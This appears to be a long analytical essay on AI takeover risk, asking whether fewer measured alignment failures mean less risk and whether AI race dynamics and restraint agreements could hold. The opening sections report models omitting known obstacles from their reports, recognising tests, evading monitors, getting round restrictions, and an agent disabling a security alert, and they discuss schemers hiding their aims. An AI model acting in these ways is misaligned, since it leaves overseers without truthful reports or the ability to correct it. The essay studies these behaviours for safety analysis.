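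Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model for later versions and planned to train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A couple of months therefore seem to have been enough to recover most of what GPT-6.1 had lost in the tests. However, GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Thezvi argues that equal scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, since each generation is better at recognising them. That inference is reasonable, though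 nobody has measured how much ground OpenAI has lost.

A model can misbehave less often than older ones and still be more dangerous, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves and people trust it with more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit. Fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs that Anthropic monitored showed the model trying to get round restrictions or use a service illegitimately. Yet Anthropic rates the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Its *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 also puts the risk at very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

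Anthropic's rating of the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" doesn't correspond to a probability, so a reader can't tell how much the risk has risen since Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible". The rating also isn't an estimate of takeover risk, which would have to include future models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the evidence can't fully support the same rating for Opus 4.8, partly because the AIs that judged its behaviour were very similar to it. Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 partly on internal monitoring and tests in real working environments, not only on artificial tests.

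### From fewer failures to less takeover risk

If a company reduces the failures it can measure by 90%, takeover risk would fall by 90% only if the improvement were just as large outside the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that every test is a proxy, and that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The same problem makes it harder to interpret the results of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert actions. A model may act covertly less often in tests partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

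Passing a test is evidence that a model isn't scheming only to the extent that a scheming model would be less likely to pass than an honest one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is scheming, and an honest model passes the tests 90% of the time. If a schemer can't recognise the tests and passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 5%. If a schemer always recognises the tests and also passes 90% of the time, the chance stays at 30%.

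OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a tester wants respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. These findings are encouraging about ordinary failures, but nobody could make the same comparison for takeover attempts, which a scheming model might delay until they would work.

The failures in tests would also need to share a cause with the behaviour that leads to takeover. Many of them look more like bad judgement than hidden aims. For example, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an OpenAI agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent decided that this included monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert. Better training might stop such mistakes without affecting a model that was hiding its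 aims.

The table shows how much this matters if the takeover risk starts at a hypothetical 30% and safety work removes 90% of the risk that has the same causes as the measured failures, but none of the rest.

| Share of takeover risk with the same causes | Risk after a 90% fall in failures | Elasticity of risk with respect to failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 1 |
| 80% | 8.4% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 16.5% | 0.26 |
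| 20% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 30% | 0 |

People who think misalignment is mostly carelessness would pick a row near the top, and those who worry mostly about scheming would pick one near the bottom. The first group could therefore conclude from a laboratory result that the problem is nearly solved, while the second remained almost as worried as before. Even the bottom row may be too optimistic if training against visible failures teaches a model to hide them.

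How often an AI gets the opportunity to do something catastrophic also affects the result. If each opportunity has an independent chance p of ending in catastrophe, the risk over n opportunities is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each of 100 independent opportunities, halving that failure rate cuts the risk of at least one failure from 9.5% to 4.9%. With 10,000 opportunities, halving it cuts the risk only from 99.995% to 99.3%. A lower failure rate therefore helps much less if companies respond to it by giving their models far more to do. However, copies of one model aren't really independent. If they all share a hidden aim, the risk depends mostly on whether the model has that aim at all, and its average rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence of whether it does.

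Finally, the improvement has to survive further training and carry over to the AIs that could take over. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models almost five times as large, which is a good sign, but those models were all much weaker than the ones companies now release. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A new model can do worse on alignment than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, even at a company that is working hard on the problem. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI itself thinks the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for trusting the next.

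Better evidence is possible. In November OpenAI let four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin checking its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups could compare how models behave in tests and in real use without relying on OpenAI's account. Researchers could also examine the shared cause directly by giving a model a hidden aim, applying the methods that reduce ordinary failures, and seeing whether the aim survives. If lying and cheating fell by 90% and the hidden aim remained, the lower rows of the table would be the better guide.

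## Whether cooperation would hold and lower the risk

Companies can know how to make an AI safer and still skip the work, because a rival might use the time to overtake them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

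A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is low, the teams are so close in capability that a small cut in safety can decide the race.

### A race between two teams

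Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) race with μ = 1, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and both start with a safety level of 80%. If one team cuts its level to 79%, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team still benefits from the cut, and the other team reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 50%, where the loss from another cut would equal the gain.

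The winner's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, but its expected payoff is now 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Both teams would therefore gain from a promise to take every precaution, but each would have an incentive to break it. If one team kept the promise, the other would do best to lower its safety to about 82%. That would raise its chance of winning from a half to two thirds and the value of the race to it from 0.5 to 0.54, while the honest team's value would fall to 0.33. A team could thus benefit from a fairly small amount of cheating, which an inspector could easily miss.

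Lower enmity changes this completely. At e = 0.5, neither of these two teams gains by cutting safety at all, and the risk is zero. With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the general result is

safety level = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

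| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by gambling. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

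Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because it lets teams judge when taking risks is to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. For example, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 20%.

This seems to count against Plan A, which makes companies publish their methods. But the model has no inspectors or penalties, so it leaves out the main purpose of publication under Plan A, which is to expose cheating. Knowledge can also calm a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up. In their later model, races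 are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

The real race probably has more than two teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several led by people who dismissed safety concerns. Certainly far fewer could afford to compete with the leading companies. The paper also argues that racing takes time and resources from alignment research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

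### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Better safety methods should help in any race, but racers may respond by taking more chances, which is known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete over a dangerous technology and learn more about it over time. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that deploys the powerful version has a better chance of winning, but it also runs a higher risk of a disaster, and its rival would suffer from that disaster too. A state that waits long enough can learn to build a version with no risk.

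An invented example shows how safety research can increase the total risk. Suppose two states will each deploy the technology once, and the powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster while the weaker version has a 5% chance. Both states consider 20% too high and use the weaker version, so the total risk is about 10%. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%. If that is low enough for both states to switch to it, the total risk rises to about 28%. After both switch, the world is safer than before the research only if the powerful version's risk is below 5%.

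In one of the paper's calculations, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can hold back at first, and they use the weaker version if the state behind catches up. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster.

More safety knowledge can therefore increase risk over part of the response curve. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger by a lot, or work on making the less powerful version of the technology safer. The added risk is smaller when enmity is high, because hostile states already deploy their most powerful technology and have less caution to lose. AI companies are probably moderately cautious. They release new models quickly, but OpenAI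 held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed to meet the company's standards, and better alignment methods would have let the company release it.

The same model suggests that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. According to the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state will cut corners if it is hostile enough and not too far behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state waits instead if it has no realistic chance of winning or could tolerate losing.

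People behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Governments may not behave like volunteers in a game, but the result is a reason to be careful with policies that try to hold a rival back. Restricting chip exports to China might make it give up the race, or might leave it just far enough behind to take more risks with safety.

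Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a more cooperative way to deal with a rival that is behind. The rival agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something by leaving. But when the rewards for being ahead are large, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

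### When restraint is in each side's own interest

In a March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that people are too quick to assume that rivals must race. Carlsmith, who also wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, where each hunter wants to help catch the stag if the other will, and to chase hares alone if the other won't. In his example, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

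Putting values on the outcomes shows what follows. Suppose the country values a world that it leads at 1, a world that its rival leads at 0.5, a world that they share at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country can then expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

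The country should hold back if its rival does, even without a treaty, and rush if its rival rushes. On these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. If it values a world led by its rival at only 0.25, all else equal, that threshold rises to 53%. Hostility makes the agreement harder, and so does a widespread belief that the other side is sure to cheat.

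This is consistent with the result that a team can gain by breaking a promise to take every precaution. Carlsmith's country chooses between holding back and an all-out rush that adds 40 percentage points of risk, while the cheating team cut its safety by only 18 points. Rivals may have good reasons to avoid an all-out race and still be tempted to cheat a little.

Carlsmith admits that his argument also fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger. A president who put the risk of extinction at 1% in every case would rush whatever the rival did, and would see no point in an agreement to slow down.

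### How restraint could work

Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint is that safety work takes time, even if AIs do most of it, so there has to be some way to stop development when a company doesn't yet know how to make its next system safe. He distinguishes restraint by one developer from restraint by several.

A single developer can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety. It can do this without anyone's permission, but only for as long as its lead lasts. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research. The remaining developers are then as dangerous as before, except for whatever they learn from that research.

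Restraint by several developers is easiest within one country, where the government can require each company to submit a safety case to a regulator before taking a dangerous step. The regulator doesn't build AI and can keep the companies' secrets, so the companies can go on competing. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to ask for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight.

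Countries have no regulator above them. They could sign a treaty, threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or join a coalition strong enough to impose rules on everyone else. Most real arrangements would mix persuasion and threats.

Carlsmith finds it harder to see how rival countries would approve new development than how they would stop it. An international body might need to know exactly how an American system worked to judge whether it was safe. The United States would expect any Chinese official on that body to send the details home, where a secret project could use them. Countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything, as in Plan A, but the leading country would then lose most of its lead in algorithms. They could also ban all further development, as MIRI wants, but Carlsmith considers the lack of any way to approve development a serious flaw.

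He wants safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, which is close to a controlled takeoff. He prefers this to one long pause after which everyone assumes that researchers have solved the problem.

### Secret projects

Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than a small team that is improving algorithms, and with better algorithms a hidden project could catch up with a leader that had stopped. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The time to catch up is then

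halving time × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ hidden project's computing power)

| Hidden project's computing power, compared with the leader's | Time to catch up | With the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 4.0 years | 2.5 to 7.1 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.8 to 7.8 years |

The middle row uses Plan A's figure for the share of chips that inspectors would miss. Plan A estimates that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That goal is further off than catching up with a leader who has stopped, but a decade still looks optimistic unless the deal also greatly slows algorithmic progress.

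An agreement to limit computing power would probably slow progress in algorithms. Researchers need chips for their experiments, fewer people would work on capabilities, and a hidden team couldn't copy new methods if nobody published them. But a hidden team could use AIs to speed up its research. Governments can also lower the limit as algorithms improve.

Making sure that no researcher was cheating would require a frightening amount of surveillance. Carlsmith also mentions that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that had no effective inspections. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that algorithmic progress may rule out a pause of several decades.

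If he is right, the value of cooperation depends on how quickly risk falls in the first few years. The imaginary forecaster Dina could expect a lot from such a deal because she thought alignment would probably take less than ten years, but Erik could not, since he thought it would probably take longer.

### A sudden jump when a deal ends

If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause but didn't use them to train better models, they could make a very large jump in capabilities as soon as the pause ended. This build-up is often called an overhang. A jump is more dangerous than steady progress because researchers get no chance to learn from the systems in between. Suppose research during a pause lowers the risk from 50% to 35%, but the jump afterwards adds 20 points. The risk would then be 55%, which is higher than the 50% it would have been without the pause.

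The size of the jump depends on what the agreement restricts. If it covers chip production as well as training, less unused computing power builds up. Plan A lets each side destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing, and Carlsmith similarly suggests that countries build approved data centres in places that are vulnerable to attack. He would also keep development going in small, approved steps, so that the restrictions hold back less progress. This works only if governments end the restrictions on purpose. A deal that collapsed suddenly could still cause a jump, especially in algorithms, which nobody can destroy.

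### An advantage for less careful actors

The developers that worry most about safety are the most likely to slow down. If only they slow down, a more reckless developer may build the decisive system. In Carlsmith's example, a country that would have finished the race first raises the risk of extinction from 50% to 60% if it alone drops out.

National regulation largely resolves this objection for companies in the same country, because it binds the reckless ones too, but the objection still applies to competition between countries. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that slowing down could help authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. An agreement could in principle hold every country where it is, but in practice a pause gives the countries that are behind more time to catch up.

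How much this matters depends on how bad one thinks it would be for a rival to win. Larsen would consider a superintelligence controlled by China worse than one controlled by a democracy, but he is willing to make concessions on this if they make alignment more likely to succeed. His position is reasonable if misalignment is the larger danger. But if the risk of AI takeover is only 1%, even a modest increase in the chance of a permanent dictatorship could outweigh everything a pause achieves.

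### Concentration of power

Restraint could itself help somebody take too much power, which is the harm that worries Carlsmith most. The danger is limited when a national regulator only approves or refuses other people's projects, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. It is much greater if countries merge all development into a single project, or if one country enforces the rules through AI-based military supremacy. Whoever controlled that project or military might be impossible to remove.

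Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date helps prevent abuse, but it also sets a known day when the restraint might end, which worsens the problem of a sudden jump.

Racing concentrates power too, since the winner may be one company or government. A fair comparison therefore weighs the power that restraint would create against the power that the winner would have. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which is worse, and he warns people who care mainly about alignment not to assume that restraint also helps prevent concentration of power.

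### The cost of delayed benefits

Delay also postpones the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which is why Bostrom's timing model recommends fairly short waits.

Carlsmith uses lower background risks than Bostrom and gives more weight to future generations. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, whereas Bostrom assumed 2.5%. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

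That condition is easy to meet, at least for the first few years. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes only a hundredth of it each year, the first year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is five times the background risk to humanity. In Bostrom's model, the best choice in the same case is not to delay. The two differ mostly in whose interests they count.

On Carlsmith's figures, waiting also stops being worthwhile once the risk from misalignment is down to 1%, because removing another hundredth of that risk gains only 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the loss from waiting. He therefore criticises people who would delay over a very small risk, or demand a formal proof of safety before allowing development to continue. Waiting would do more harm if weaker AIs were meanwhile making it easier to create biological weapons.

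A pause could also last much longer than anyone intended. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, there is a considerable chance that society would end up with an indefinite ban in practice, and some existing bans on other technologies may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't think permanent restraint is really an option, because enforcement would be too imperfect. His reply is only partly reassuring because it relies on the ban failing.

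### Whether governments would make a deal and keep it

Many people accept that restraint would help but dismiss it as politically impossible. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes fun of people who think they might build a machine that can remake the world but consider it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* argues that countries have delayed or given up a surprising variety of technologies, including some that once looked strategically promising and almost inevitable. Historians probably undercount these cases, because a technology that nobody deployed leaves fewer traces. These cases are a reason for slightly more optimism about restraining AI, but not a strong one, since few of those technologies can have offered as much money and power as AI does.

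Governments can also make enormous efforts when they feel threatened. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money, an example Carlsmith takes from the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. But the Allies could see their enemy, whereas the clearest evidence of misalignment might come too late.

Critics of *AI 2040* doubt that American politics could produce Plan A. One reader thought the scenario was hardly worth considering because a US administration was so unlikely to be as rational as the plan requires. This reader would rather persuade the largest developers one by one to accept some delay, and push for modest regulation that makes them use more of their computing power for safety.

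The plan puts the chance that anything like it will be adopted at only 5–20%, so the odds aren't really in dispute. A plan can still be worth pursuing at such odds. If it would lower the risk from 80% to 40%, a 10% chance of adopting it would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points on average. But campaigners can take credit only for the amount they add to that chance, and a more modest policy with better prospects might be worth more.

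A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid for critical advice thinks the scenario focuses too much on the race with China and too little on domestic politics. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and China's leaders care a great deal about stability, so each country might slow down for its own reasons. Like Carlsmith, he worries that people who assume distrust between the two countries help create it. He thinks a treaty that grew out of national laws would be more durable than one imposed from above, which a government could use to tighten its control at home.

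He also objects to how fast the plan would move after the deal. In the scenario, experts turn alignment into a science in 2038 and hand over control in 2040, which leaves most people no time to understand the decision or agree to it. Moving more slowly would give them that time, but the deal would have to last longer.

Cooperation agreements often broke down in Larsen's war games, which is some evidence about whether they would hold in reality. He doesn't say how often this happened, and players may be quicker to break a treaty than real governments, which have to live with the consequences. But the games show that people who take the danger seriously can find ways for a deal to fail, and Larsen supports measures that would make a deal harder to leave.

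Small differences in an agreement's yearly chance of collapse matter a lot over long periods. If that chance is 3%, the agreement has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 40% chance of lasting thirty. If it is 10%, those figures fall to 35% and 4%. Nobody knows the real rate for AI agreements, but unless it is very low, an agreement is much more likely to last through a ten-year plan than a thirty-year one.

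### Promises and enforceable limits in 2026

Developers and governments took several steps on cooperation in 2026, but most were promises. An enforceable limit needs a rule, a way to catch people who break it, and a penalty large enough to deter them. In the two-team race, a team could raise its expected payoff by at most about 0.044 by cheating on full precautions. If inspectors had a one in five chance of catching the team, the penalty would have to be at least 0.22, or nearly half its expected payoff from the race.

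In February, Anthropic gave up one of the stronger promises, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The race models predict this behaviour, since a developer without a lead falls behind if it pauses. The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by six weeks was also voluntary.

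In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei sought an extra year or two for safety. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. In November, OpenAI let in the first outside groups. Evaluators can make cheating easier to detect but can't punish it. A year or two is well short of Plan A's decade, though it is several times most companies' lead.

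The White House accord of 29 September went further in one respect, by bringing in the government. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

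The United States and China have barely begun to cooperate on AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits what anyone may build. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

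Talks can still be useful if the situation is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each country then needs some confidence that the other will hold back. An incident channel might slowly build that confidence. A president who promises not to slow down weakens it, because China then has less reason to expect the United States to match its restraint.
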